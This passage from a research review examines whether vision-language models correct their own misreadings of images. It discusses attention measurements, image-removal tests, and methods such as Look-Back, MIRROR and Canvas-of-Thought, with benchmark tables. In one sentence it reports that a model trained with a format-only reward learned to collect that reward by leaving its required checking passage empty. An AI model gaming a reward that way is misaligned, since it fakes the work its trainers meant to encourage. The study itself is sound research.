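The largest gain, Qwen2-VL-7B's jump from 50.8% to 80.4% on POPE, a test that asks whether a given object is present, is much less convincing. Half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes", and an F1 score of 3.4 means that the original model got almost none of these right. Nguyen and colleagues themselves describe this baseline as collapsed. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model whose baseline was sound, gained about one point on the same questions. Qwen2-VL-7B's gain of 14.5 points on RealWorldQA, a test using everyday photographs,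 is suspicious for a similar reason, because its baseline of 40.0% was well below the older model's 53.6%. On most of the other tests of perception and reasoning, the gains ranged from nothing to about two points.

It is also unclear whether emotional language contributed to the visual gains, because Nguyen and colleagues compared it with other prompts only on a safety test, where success meant refusing harmful requests. LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 71.6% of these requests at first, 48.6% after a plain request to check its answer, and 31.2% after an emotional one. Refusing a request is a different skill from counting or reading a chart. The algorithm they give also does not show the first model its earlier answer. The model simply answers again with a new prompt, and another model chooses. The visual gains are therefore evidence that prompts can draw out better readings, but not that a model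 can detect its own mistakes.

### Leading models in 2026

Most of the models in these experiments are small or long superseded. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For one task, they generated 50 scenes with 121 to 200 small shapes each and asked the models to list every shape with its position and give the number of shapes of each type.

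GPT-6.1 listed every shape correctly in 20 of the scenes but gave wrong counts for 19 of them. For one scene, it correctly listed all 173 shapes and then gave counts that added up to 188. Claude Sonnet 5.5 listed every shape correctly in 39 scenes and gave wrong counts for all 39. The models read these images almost perfectly, then failed at the arithmetic. A critic without the image could repair this error, as it could with the miscounted list of six chairs. A short program that counted the list entries removed between 71% and 84% of the counting error for the two models. Combining the answers from three separate calls removed at most 23%.

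Shi, Gan and Jiang also gave the models screenshots and asked them to click on a particular button or menu item. They measured how often a second answer disagreed with the first, to see whether repetition exposes mistakes. A second call to GPT-6.1 exposed 17% of its misses, evidently because it tended to make the same mistake each time. A call to a different, cheaper model exposed 61% but also raised more false alarms.

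Choosing among answers worked better than voting on 600 difficult screenshots. A vote over clicks from all three models missed 12.3% of the targets. When Gemini 3.8 scored the same clicks and compared those that disagreed, the miss rate was 9.3%. But Gemini was judging other models' answers as well as its own, and it received close-up crops with the candidate points marked. So a current model can be a useful judge of visual answers, though the conditions here were much more favorable than those in *Aha Moment Revisited*.

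Fairly recent models can also be worse at correcting errors than at detecting them. *ReViCo* (2026) tests whether models can find and correct mistakes in writing that appears in an image. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 75.9 for detecting that an image contained a mistake but only 35.4 for correcting it. *MMPCBench* (2026) gives models flawed questions and images. It reports a similar gap between recognising that something is wrong and diagnosing it precisely, in a group of models that included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The errors in both tests are in the input, so the models were not revising their own earlier answers.

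On some tasks, reading the image remains the main obstacle even for strong models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) sets 85 problems that require repeated, active looking. Three people averaged 96.1%. Claude Fable 5 solved three problems. GPT-5.5 solved two with its reasoning switched off, the same number as when it did not receive the image, and its highest reasoning effort raised that only to nine.

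## Going back to the image during revision

A model that has access to the image during revision can check its statements against it. Its earlier text may contain errors, but those errors don't alter the image. Looking again can recover only details that survived encoding, and it helps only if the model actually does it. Researchers have tried to establish whether models look again by measuring attention.

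### How attention changes as the text grows

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token in the context a weight. The weights from one head add up to one. Shi and colleagues measure a layer's attention to the image as

S(t) = (1/H) × Σ_h Σ_v A_h(t, v)

where t is the token being written, H is the number of heads, v runs over the image tokens and A_h(t, v) is the weight that head h gives to image token v. S(t) is therefore the share of the layer's attention that goes to the image.

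Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tracked this share in eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. The share peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. Jian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Again, Think Slowly*, found that it fell to 20–30% of its initial level after about 300 tokens.

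Some of this decline is arithmetic, because the image has to share a fixed total of attention with more and more text. If a model spread its attention evenly over an image of 784 tokens, a question of 50 tokens and its own answer, the image's share would fall from 94% to 69% over the first 300 tokens of the answer, or to about three quarters of its initial level. With an image of only 100 tokens, the share would fall to a third of its initial level. The decline that Jian and colleagues measured is steeper than either, so the models probably did shift attention towards their own text, but a falling share alone does not establish this.

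### Why attention weights are weak evidence

An attention weight shows how much a head draws on a token, but not what the network does with the result. *Beyond Correlation* (2026) proves that two simple networks can have identical attention weights but react differently when an image token is replaced with zeros. Information from the image may also have passed into the model's internal representation of the text, where later tokens can use it without attending to the image again.

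Researchers had similar doubts about earlier language models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews two studies from 2019. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often had little effect, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes caused severe failures.

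Attention does carry some information, though. *VAttnPO* (2026) hid the reasoning tokens that had attended most to the relevant part of the image. This lowered the probability of the model's original answer much more than hiding the same number of other tokens did. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) kept the total attention to the image fixed and changed only where it fell. This changed some answers, so a total such as S(t) leaves out important information. But even ideally placed attention recovered only 49% to 60% of the cases studied.

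### Taking the image away

A more direct test is to remove the image tokens partway through an answer, as Osaka and colleagues did in their counting experiment. Sammani and Deligiannis ran the same kind of test on their eight models. The table shows Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on four sets of questions.

| Image removed after | LogicVista | WeMath | MMStar | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 51.6 | 74.3 | 62.3 | 75.7 |
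| 50 tokens | 27.9 | 67.6 | 56.9 | 74.2 |
| 100 tokens | 35.5 | 70.3 | 60.8 | 75.5 |
| 200 tokens | 46.0 | 73.6 | 61.1 | 75.6 |
| 300 tokens | 47.5 | 73.9 | 61.8 | 75.6 |

When the cut came after 200 tokens, accuracy fell by less than two points in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and test. The exception was Qwen3-VL-32B on LogicVista, a set of visual logic problems, where accuracy fell by 5.6 points.

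These small losses are less informative than they look, because many answers had ended before the cut. On HallusionBench, which tests whether illusions and false expectations mislead models, hardly any answers were long enough for a cut at 200 tokens to matter.

Jian and colleagues measured the image's influence on each next word. They compared the model's probabilities for the next token with the image, p, and without it, q, using the Hellinger distance:

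H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √( Σ_i (√p_i − √q_i)² )

The distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. It fell sharply as the answer got longer. It was lower for OpenVLThinker-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason, than for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from.

Relying less on the image later in an answer may be reasonable, since a model doesn't need the photograph to add up six chairs it has already listed. But if models often corrected their misreadings by checking the image late in their reasoning, removing it would make their answers less accurate. The small losses in accuracy on long answers suggest that models correct few misreadings this way.

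### Look Light, Think Heavy

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated the visual steps of a problem from the textual ones. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn intermediate steps of mathematics and logic problems into separate questions, or probes. A visual probe might be whether two shapes in a diagram are similar, and a textual probe might be to solve an equation derived from the diagram. A manual check found 93.0% of the mathematics probes and 88.5% of the logic probes to be sound.

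Models did worse on the visual probes than on the textual ones, by an average of 20%, and accuracy on the visual probes more closely tracked accuracy on the full problems. The gap shows that the visual steps were harder, but fading attention is unlikely to be the main reason, because each probe was a fresh question without a long solution to the original problem in the model's context.

Jin and colleagues divided each chain of thought into ten equal parts to see when models reconsider the image. They then used GPT-4.1 to label the parts where the model questioned its reading of the image and those where it questioned its reasoning. Doubts about the image declined steadily along the chain, while doubts about the reasoning rose until midway and then fell.

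The labels describe only what the models wrote, so we can't tell from them whether the models used the image again. Some decline would also make sense if a model reads the diagram first and calculates afterwards.

Jin and colleagues also covered critical parts of the images with mosaics. The models then expressed more doubt of both kinds, but they seldom acted on it by declining to answer.

### Prompting and training models to look again

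*Look-Back* (Yang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tried to make models return to the image without giving them a new one. (The method is unrelated to the LookBack procedure in *VISCO*.) It first prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write a separate passage checking its reasoning against the image. In the paper's example, the model's attention to the image rose during this passage. The model wrote such a passage for 62% of the questions in five mathematics tests, and its average score rose from 48.3 to 50.3.

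They then trained the model to do this more reliably. It first learned from worked examples to which o4-mini, with access to the correct answers, had added checks against the image. During reinforcement learning, it received a slightly higher reward for including a check. One version of the model checks the image while reasoning, and the other checks it after reaching a first solution.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mathematics, five tests | Perception, three tests |
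|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.5 | 74.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 53.9 | 77.5 |
| Look-Back, check during reasoning | 55.5 | 79.6 |
| Look-Back, check after first solution | 56.4 | 78.3 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement in mathematics, and Look-Back added another 1.6 or 2.5 points. In perception, Look-Back added 2.1 or 0.8 points. The reward depended only on the format of the answer, not on whether the model had used the image. When Yang and colleagues trained the older Qwen2-VL in the same way, it learned to get the reward by leaving the checking passage empty.

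Jian and colleagues rewarded attention directly in their model, Reflection-V. They also built training examples that return to the image repeatedly. A language model that could not see the picture worked on the problem and asked a vision-language model for visual details as it needed them. The researchers discarded problems solved after a single exchange and had the rest rewritten as continuous reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned an extra reward equal to

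(attention to the image in the second half of the answer) / (attention in the first half)

multiplied by 0.5. A wrong answer earned none of this reward.

The 7-billion-parameter version scored 33.9 on MATH-Vision, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 25.1. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, they scored 61.3 and 54.3. Jian and colleagues also trained a version without the attention reward, which scored only 0.8 to 1.8 points lower on each of five tests. Replacing the examples with reasoning based on image captions lowered scores more, by 2.9 to 4.8 points.

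Reflection-V also depended more on the image late in its answers, as measured by both Hellinger distance and attention. The Hellinger result makes it less likely that training merely inflated the attention weights. But both studies report final accuracy, not how many wrong answers the models corrected, so the gains may come partly from reading the image better the first time.

### MIRROR, step by step

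Zhang and colleagues developed MIRROR to make the second look explicit. With the photograph of six chairs, it would work like this:

1. The model answers that there are five chairs.
2. It names the statement it doubts, for instance that there is no chair at the far end of the table.
3. It requests a mark by giving a phrase for the region, such as "far end of the table", and a colour and shape. Separate software finds the region and draws the mark on a copy of the photograph.
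4. The model receives the marked copy along with the question and its earlier text.
5. It revises the answer, then either requests another mark or stops.

An untrained model is poor at going back to the image during revision, so Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 24,000 examples. Many of these began as dialogues in which a "teacher" model that had the correct answer corrected a "student" model. They had the teacher's comments rewritten in the first person, as if the student had noticed its own mistakes.

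The table compares the original model, the trained model answering once without marks, and the full system.

| Test | Original model | Trained, without the loop | Full MIRROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 68.66 | 68.24 | 82.02 |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 86.45 | 87.95 | 94.42 |
| VStarBench (small details) | 75.39 | 76.44 | 83.77 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 86.08 | 86.56 | 87.92 |
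| MATH-Vision | 23.36 | 27.30 | 28.29 |

Nearly all of the improvement on the first three tests depended on the loop, but most of the improvement on MATH-Vision occurred without it. This fits the pattern that looking at the image again helps perception more than deduction.

The version without the loop also lacks the marks, so the table cannot separate the two. Zhang and colleagues did so in part on MM-Vet, a test that combines several visual skills:

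| Version | MM-Vet |
|---|---|
| Original model | 56.6 |
| Original model with marks | 57.9 |
| Original model prompted to use the full loop | 57.1 |
| Trained, one answer, no marks | 59.9 |
| Trained, with marks but no loop | 62.7 |
| Trained, with marks and the loop | 66.7 |

Marking the photograph and using the revision loop each helped the trained model but did little for the original one. The results don't include a trained model that goes through the loop with the unmarked photograph, which would test text-only revision with the image in view. Without that comparison, we can't conclude that revision needs a returned image.

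MIRROR corrected many of its own answers. It continued past its first answer on 19.8% of the MM-Vet questions. Of these answers, 69.0% went from wrong to right and 3.5% from right to wrong. When the original model was prompted to use the loop on the same questions, 28.5% of its answers went from wrong to right and 15.0% from right to wrong.

These figures imply that revision raised MIRROR's score by about

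0.198 × (69.0 − 3.5) = 13 points,

so its first answers would have scored only about 54. This is a rough estimate, because MM-Vet also gives partial credit, but it is lower than the 59.9 that the trained model scored when it answered only once. Some of the corrections may therefore have repaired mistakes that the model would not have made in a single attempt. The fairer measure of what the loop and the marks add together is the difference between 59.9 and 66.7.

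### How much help the marks give

To place the marks, MIRROR uses Molmo-7B, a separate vision-language model about the same size as the model under test, to turn the phrase into a position in the image. Another model, SAM 2.1, can optionally outline the object there. Because it relies on a separate model, MIRROR is not intrinsic self-correction, although the model under test chooses what to recheck and when to stop.

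The position of Molmo's mark is new information, because it comes from a second model that interprets the image separately. The marked copy otherwise shows the same scene as the original, and Molmo does not provide the correct answer. But if Molmo puts a point on the sixth chair, it has mostly located that chair for the model revising its answer.

Molmo could help even more on POPE. When the question is whether there is a dog in the picture, a mark on a dog suggests the answer is yes. If Molmo finds nothing, the software returns the original image without a mark, which may suggest the answer is no. Zhang and colleagues do not report how Molmo would score on POPE by itself, so it is unclear how much of the gain from 87.95 to 94.42 reflects Molmo's judgement. They acknowledge the reliance on an outside model as a limitation and suggest that future systems could use the main model to locate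 objects.

### A missing state or an unused image?

Getting a model to use the original image better helps text-only revision much more than it should if revision failed because it lacked an external state. In the image-swap experiment by Shi and colleagues, the thinking variant of Qwen3-VL-8B answered 76.0% of the questions correctly when it saw only the second image. After reasoning about the first image and writing a reminder to look again, it answered 36.6% correctly. Doubling the weights on the image tokens raised this to 54.8%, and a reminder from the user raised it to 67.5%. Neither change gave the model a drawing, a mark or any other new evidence.

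In one of the middle layers, attention to the image roughly doubled after the model's own reminder but rose to 3.6 times its earlier level after the user's. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models can detect the change but fail to attend to it. The attention experiment supports this but recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, so attention is only part of the explanation.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of MIRROR with Look-Back supports the same conclusion. Both systems start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Look-Back answers without marks or help from a second model. The table gives the score of the better Look-Back version on each test.

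| Test | Original model | Look-Back | MIRROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 56.6 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 44.3 | 50.4 | 51.5 |
| OCRBench | 83.2 | 88.6 | 92.0 |
| POPE | 86.5 | 89.8 | 94.4 |

Look-Back achieved about 85% of MIRROR's improvement on the first two tests, 61% on OCRBench and 42% on POPE. These percentages are only a rough comparison because the systems were trained differently and some of Look-Back's improvement comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. Even so, most of the improvement on three of the four tests did not require returning the image to the model.

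When a detail survives encoding, then, the model mainly fails to use the image it already has. If the encoder lost or blurred the detail, the model would need new evidence, such as a closer view.

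## Drawing the model's hypothesis and checking the picture

Besides taking a closer view to see more of the scene, a model can draw its current interpretation of it, then compare the drawing with the original image or search the drawing for contradictions. According to Sun and colleagues, text-only revision fails because it lacks this kind of check.

### What counts as a rendered state

An external state is a record outside the model's running text that the model can change and inspect. It becomes a rendered state when the model writes or edits the record, software turns it into a picture by fixed rules, and the model receives the picture. In the chair example, the record might list the coordinates of six rectangles, one for the table and five for the chairs. A drawing program turns the list into a plan seen from above, and the model receives the plan alongside the photograph.

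A model can also receive other things during revision, and they carry different information.

| What the model receives | Example | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered state | a plan showing five chairs | the model's hypothesis |
| Crop | an enlargement of the far end of the table | the input image |
| Program's output | "5", from code that counts the listed chairs | the hypothesis and a calculation |
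| Simulator's response | "blocked", after a step into a maze wall | the model's action and the simulated world |
| Label | "wrong" | the correct answer |

A crop can reveal the sixth chair by itself, but the plan cannot, because it contains only the chairs the model already believes are there. Similarly, a simulator that holds the true maze will block a step through a wall the model overlooked, whereas the model's own drawing will have a gap there. An image generator's picture does not meet the second condition, because it may differ from what the model described.

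### How Canvas-of-Thought works

In Canvas-of-Thought, Sun and colleagues' system, the external state is a web page. Each shape or piece of text on the page is an element with its own name and attributes such as position and colour. The model edits the page with four commands. *Insert* adds an element, *modify* changes its attributes, *replace* swaps it for a new one, and *delete* removes it along with everything inside it. The model can therefore move one bar of a chart by naming it, without rewriting the rest of the chart.

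The procedure runs as a loop:

1. A browser turns the page, which is empty at first, into a picture.
2. The model receives the question, the original image, the picture of the page, and the earlier commands and critiques.
3. The model writes a short thought, followed by a command or a final answer. A final answer ends the procedure.
4. Software carries out the command and renders the page again.
5. The critic compares the new picture with the original image and lists wrong attributes, objects that should not be there and spatial conflicts.
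6. The system stores the command and the critique, discards the thought and starts the next round.

Discarding the thought keeps mistaken sentences out of the context. This may help even without a drawing, since Fan and colleagues found that deleting outdated descriptions greatly improved revision. However, the model determines when to stop and answer, and the critic examines only the page, so nothing checks the final answer.

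Sun and colleagues describe the critic as a second agent, but in the prompts for one of their tests, the same model critiques its own drawing. The message that returns the picture includes an instruction to critique it, and the model does so at the start of its next turn. Any weakness in how that model reads images therefore affects both the drawing and the check.

One of their examples concerns a bar chart of fuel costs that the model has to copy. In the first version the drawing area was 300 units wide, but the third bar began at 280 and was 87 units wide, so it ended at 367. The model wrote a note on the page listing this and other faults, including a slightly wrong shade of purple. It then replaced the drawing with three bars 70 units wide, 25 units apart, with a margin of 20 on each side:

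20 + (3 × 70) + (2 × 25) + 20 = 300.

Finally, the model deleted the note and gave the finished code. It could have detected the overflow without a picture, since 280 + 87 is more than 300, but it could find the wrong shade only by comparing the copy with the original.

The page can also serve as memory. For a puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube, the model coloured each pair of opposite faces as it identified them. There was no mistake to correct, but the colours saved the model from keeping track of the pairs in text.

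### What the three tests measure

Sun and colleagues evaluated the system on RBench-V, VCode and MathVista, which use drawings in different ways.

*RBench-V* (Guo, Chu and colleagues, 2025) tests the first of these with 803 questions that should require drawing, such as adding a line to a geometric figure or tracing a path through a maze. Of these, 176 are on mathematics, 157 on physics, 195 on counting and 275 from games. Human experts scored 82.3%, and the best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 25.8%. The mathematics questions require drawing less than they appear to. Guo and colleagues describe how o3 solved a problem about a square and a rectangle by giving the corners coordinates and doing algebra, where a person would probably have used a geometric argument.

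*VCode* (Lin, Zheng et al., 2025) tests how faithfully models can draw an image. Models reproduce images in SVG, a format that lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours. Another model then answers a question about the original image while looking only at the copy. Of the 464 questions, 218 come from MM-Vet, 146 from MMMU and 100 from CV-Bench, which covers counting, position, depth and distance. The answering model got 61.7% right with the original images and 46.8% with GPT-5's drawings, the highest score for any model drawing unaided. A high score on VCode shows that a method makes faithful copies, but it is weaker evidence that drawing helps a model correct its reasoning.

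MathVista combines 6,141 questions from 28 existing datasets and three new ones. The model sees a figure or photograph and gives a short answer, so any drawing it makes is only a means to that answer. The results for Canvas-of-Thought cover algebra, geometry, general visual questions and questions about figures.

### Results on RBench-V

The baselines were a single chain of thought, a search over alternative lines of reasoning, reasoning with external tools such as programs, and text reflection, in which the model solves the problem, then reflects on its answer and refines it. The table gives each method's overall accuracy on RBench-V and the maximum number of attempts or rounds.

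| Method | Maximum attempts | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1 | 17.4 | 30.0 |
| Text reflection | 6 | 12.7 | 25.8 |
| Search | 10 | 20.2 | 30.4 |
| Programs | 6 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
| Canvas | 6 | 32.4 | 31.5 |

Text reflection lowered both models' scores in all four subjects. GPT-5's score fell 4.7 points from the 17.4 it got with chain of thought. If its first attempts were as accurate as its chain-of-thought answers, it must have changed at least 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. For Gemini, the minimum is 14%. These losses don't show why this form of reflection was unreliable. The models may have needed a drawing, or they may have abandoned right answers too easily, as they often do on problems written entirely in words.

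The canvas almost doubled GPT-5's score, but its score without the canvas looks suspiciously low. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, scored 25.2 with an ordinary chain of thought, and its 49.4 in mathematics was higher than GPT-5's score with the canvas. In physics, the canvas raised GPT-5's score from 15.3 to 47.1, about what Gemini scored without it. Some of GPT-5's improvement may therefore come from a procedure that would have made it reason more carefully even without a picture.

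Gemini's overall score for the canvas contains an error. The canvas beat programs in each of the four subjects, so it can't have scored lower overall. Weighting the subjects by their number of questions gives

(176 × 49.4 + 157 × 48.3 + 195 × 26.6 + 275 × 18.9) / 803 = 33.2

instead of 31.5. The same calculation reproduces the published totals for Gemini's other methods that I checked: chain of thought, text reflection and programs. With the corrected total, the canvas is 1.4 points ahead of programs, mainly because of the games, where it scored 18.9 against 15.6. In the other three subjects its lead was half a point or less.

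### Where text reflection helped

On MathVista, text reflection brought some gains.

| Model and method | Algebra | Geometry | Visual questions | Figure questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, chain of thought | 82.9 | 83.2 | 54.8 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5, text reflection | 82.4 | 82.8 | 59.1 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5, canvas | 83.9 | 82.2 | 62.0 | 72.5 |
| Gemini, chain of thought | 84.7 | 86.1 | 69.3 | 84.4 |
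| Gemini, text reflection | 84.2 | 85.7 | 70.8 | 84.6 |
| Gemini, canvas | 86.1 | 89.9 | 70.9 | 84.6 |

Reflection raised GPT-5's accuracy on visual questions by 4.3 points, which is 60% of the canvas's gain. For Gemini, it achieved nearly all of the canvas's gain on those questions. It slightly lowered accuracy in algebra and geometry. If text-only revision could draw only on stored knowledge, we would not expect its clearest gains to be on general visual questions. However, these are differences in final accuracy, and some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

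The canvas raised Gemini's geometry score by 3.8 points but lowered GPT-5's by one, even though drawing ought to help with geometry.

The VCode scores reported for text reflection probably involve no reflection, so they are poor evidence for or against text-only revision. They closely match the scores that Lin and colleagues published for drawings made in a single pass. All 11 of Gemini's scores are identical, including those for individual skills, as are ten of GPT-5's 11, and the other differs by 0.1. This undermines the comparison on the CV-Bench questions, where reflection appears to help. GPT-5 scores 55.4 with a chain of thought, 59.2 with reflection and 61.2 with the canvas, and Gemini scores 51.3, 56.4 and 60.5.

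### The page or the critic?

Sun and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the editable canvas from that of the critic by comparing text reflection, the canvas without the critic, and the full system. However, the "Iterative Reflection" row in this comparison repeats the chain-of-thought scores from their main results, so the table below uses the reflection scores from those results instead.

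| Model and test | Chain of thought | Text reflection | Canvas, no critic | Canvas with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, RBench-V | 17.4 | 12.7 | 26.9 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5, MM-Vet | 42.8 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5, MMMU | 44.5 | 42.5 | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5, CV-Bench | 55.4 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 61.2 |
| Gemini, RBench-V | 30.0 | 25.8 | 30.8 | 31.5 |
| Gemini, MM-Vet | 42.7 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 44.2 |
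| Gemini, MMMU | 44.5 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini, CV-Bench | 51.3 | 56.4 | 56.1 | 60.5 |

The correction matters most on CV-Bench. In the published comparison, the canvas alone appears to add 4.8 points for Gemini and 4.3 for GPT-5. Compared with the restored scores, it lowers Gemini's score by 0.3 points and raises GPT-5's by only 0.5, and nearly all of the improvement comes when the critic is added. The restored scores probably come from drawings made in one pass. If so, an editable canvas did almost nothing for these copies until the model was also told to compare them with the original. CV-Bench contributes only 100 questions, so the differences are small in absolute terms.

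On RBench-V, the canvas produced most of GPT-5's improvement. With the canvas alone, GPT-5 scored 14.2 points above text reflection and 9.5 above chain of thought, compared with 19.7 and 15.0 for the full system. Gemini with the canvas alone scored only 0.8 points above chain of thought, so the canvas mainly avoided the drop in score that text reflection caused. Adding the critic raised Gemini's score by another 0.7 points, or 2.4 with the corrected total.

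This difference between the tests makes sense. The critic helps improve a copy of an image by finding where it differs from the original. A physics or counting problem may benefit more from a place to keep intermediate results.

The condition with the canvas but no critic probably still showed the model its drawing. In the published algorithm, the model receives the rendered page at the start of each round, before the critic acts, and the only difference given in the description of the ablation is the missing critical feedback. If the drawing remained, the canvas-only scores already include whatever the model gained from looking at it, and the critic's contribution is the value of an explicit comparison, whereas if the drawing was also missing, that contribution includes the value of seeing it.

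Neither possibility isolates the effect of the picture. A test of that would need a model that edits the same page with the same critic but never sees the page rendered, so that the critic compares the page's code with the original image. The canvas also breaks the reasoning into small steps and discards old thoughts, and both changes could help text-only reasoning too.

### Figure It Out

In *Figure It Out*, the experiment with mathematics problems stated in words, Chen and colleagues let the model write text or code for up to three rounds. They trained it on 103,000 problems, which another language model had labelled by whether a diagram was likely to help. A right answer reached with working code earned an extra reward of 1.0 if the label was yes and 0.2 if it was no. The reward did not depend on whether the diagram was accurate or whether the model had used it.

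Across seven sets of problems, the trained model averaged 74.1%, compared with 67.3% before training and 69.2% after training to reason in text only. When the researchers removed the extra reward, the model wrote more code early in training but soon stopped writing any. This version scored 70.0% on AIME 2025, about nine points below the full system, and 49% on BeyondAIME, about five points below.

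The version that ran code but received only text achieved about 80% of the full system's improvement over the untrained model on AIME 2025, so most of that improvement did not need diagrams. On BeyondAIME the figure was 36%, but each version answered each problem only once, compared with 64 times on AIME 2025, so the gap between the versions could easily shrink in another run.

Much of the checking can be numerical, as in an example where two squares of equal area overlap so that each has a corner at the other's centre. The task is to divide their combined area by the area of the overlap. With squares of area 1, the overlap is 0.25 and the combined area is 1.75, so the ratio is 7. The model repeated the calculation with squares of area 4 and got 7 again, which supports the first result through calculation rather than through the picture.

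Chen and colleagues make a better case for diagrams with a problem about a mathematical function. Printed results can confirm the function's value at the points the model chose to test, but a plot also shows its overall shape and roughly where it crosses zero. The model may then find a solution it wasn't searching for. A program could also search for crossings, but only if the model had included that search in the code.

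### Revising charts, interfaces and vector graphics

A picture of the result should be especially useful when a model reproduces an image in code, because the model can compare it with the original. *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write code that recreated a chart. It then ran the code and returned the resulting chart, or an error message if the code failed, and the models revised their code. Qwen3-VL-8B's average score for matching the chart's elements rose from 65.1 to 66.6, which looks like successful visual correction.

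Most of that gain came from programs that had failed to run at first. The share that ran rose from 74.8% to 85.5%. The table covers only charts whose code ran both before and after revision, so for these charts the models received a picture of their first attempt.

| Model | Charts improved | Charts made worse | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1% | 13.9% | −0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 15.9% | 14.5% | +0.22 |
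| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.0% | 14.5% | −1.03 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 13.4% | 13.5% | −0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 12.0% | +0.85 |

The error messages were text, so the repairs to broken code did not depend on a rendered state. With a rendered chart, only GPT-4o improved clearly more charts than it made worse. The other four models were given the original chart and their own version and told to keep modifying the code, but they gained almost nothing on average. A rendered state and a target to compare it with are evidently not enough for reliable correction, at least in models without special training.

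*Coding with Eyes* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing revision with and without pictures. Its benchmark has 984 tasks in which a model must recreate a desktop program from screenshots and written instructions. In the text-only condition, Gemini 3 Flash looked for faults by reading the code and running commands. In the other conditions, an agent clicked through the program, looked at the screen, and described each fault to the part of the system that repairs the code, with or without a screenshot.

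| Finding faults | Repairing faults | Tasks solved | Visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| text only | text only | 24.8% | 0.519 |
| screen | text only | 27.6% | 0.539 |
| screen | text and screenshot | 28.3% | 0.558 |

Seeing the screen helped more with finding faults than with repairing them. It added about 28 solved tasks when used to find faults, while a screenshot added only about six more when used during repair. Once a missing button has been described in words, an agent may not need to see the screen to fix it. Screenshots still improved the program's appearance. The comparison overstates the value of pictures alone, because the agent that saw the screen could also operate the program and discover that a button did nothing.

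The benefit was even smaller for repairs to existing software. The system in *SVRepair* (2026) resolved 172 of 517 problems with visual feedback and 169 without it. Its detector correctly identified 251 of 336 unresolved cases, with 41 false alarms. But of the 162 submissions that received another round of feedback, only eight were eventually resolved. The run without feedback resolved none of those 162, so it must have resolved five more of the remaining problems than the run with feedback did. The system was much better at detection than repair, the reverse of what *VISCO* found for most of its models' critiques of visual answers.

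Lin and colleagues measured the effect of comparing each vector drawing with the original and revising its code. The scores are for the MM-Vet part of VCode.

| Model | First drawing | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 37.5 | 38.8 | 39.5 |
| GLM-4.5V | 33.1 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 34.1 | 36.3 |

All three models improved over two rounds, but Claude improved more with a method that did not render a drawing. It scored 43.0 when it first described the image in words and then wrote the code from that description alone. The description must therefore have preserved more of the information needed to answer the questions than direct copying did.

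Outside tools helped far more. With detected objects, outlines and transcribed text, Claude scored 54.1, and adding revision raised this only to 54.2. Part of the gain from the tools came from labels. The prompt used with the tools allowed the model to write the name of a famous person, place or painting on the drawing, so a model reading the drawing could identify the Trevi Fountain from its label even if the picture was inaccurate. The score for knowledge questions rose from 13.9 to 40.8.

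Renderings of an agent's own work also seem to help with animated web pages. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *AnimWeb-Bench* that coding agents rebuilt such pages more accurately when they inspected individual frames of the original video and received renderings of their own pages. The frames gave the agents more information about the target, so the improvement can't be attributed to the renderings alone.

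### When there is a target to match

When a drawing is supposed to reproduce something the critic can see, such as a chart, the critic can check it for missing parts, extra parts and wrong positions. Sun and colleagues give an example from MathVista in which the model swapped points C and D when it redrew a geometric figure. The redrawn figure looked fine on its own, so a critic could find the mistake only by comparing it with the original.

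Often the critic can compare only part of a drawing with the original image. If a model redraws a maze and adds a route, the critic can compare the walls with the original, but it can check the route only against the rules, such as never crossing a wall, because the original shows no route. If the model drew the walls wrong, a route can follow the rules in the drawing and still be impossible in the real maze.

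Other drawings have no visual target. In *IntroSVG* (2026), a model turns a written request into a vector graphic, then looks at the result and critiques it against the request alone. If the request is for a red circle inside a square, the model can reject a circle that sticks out but not one that is too small, because the request gives no size. Checking for consistency rules out impossible or contradictory drawings, but many wrong drawings still pass.

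Matching has the opposite problem: it can flag differences that don't matter. In the triangle-counting example, after the critic had found the missing inner line, it flagged that the new drawing was symmetrical while the original leaned to one side, though it wrote that this did not affect the count. Such feedback would be useful on VCode, where the goal is a faithful copy, but on a counting question it adds another round in which the model could spoil something that was right.

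### When the critic misreads the pictures

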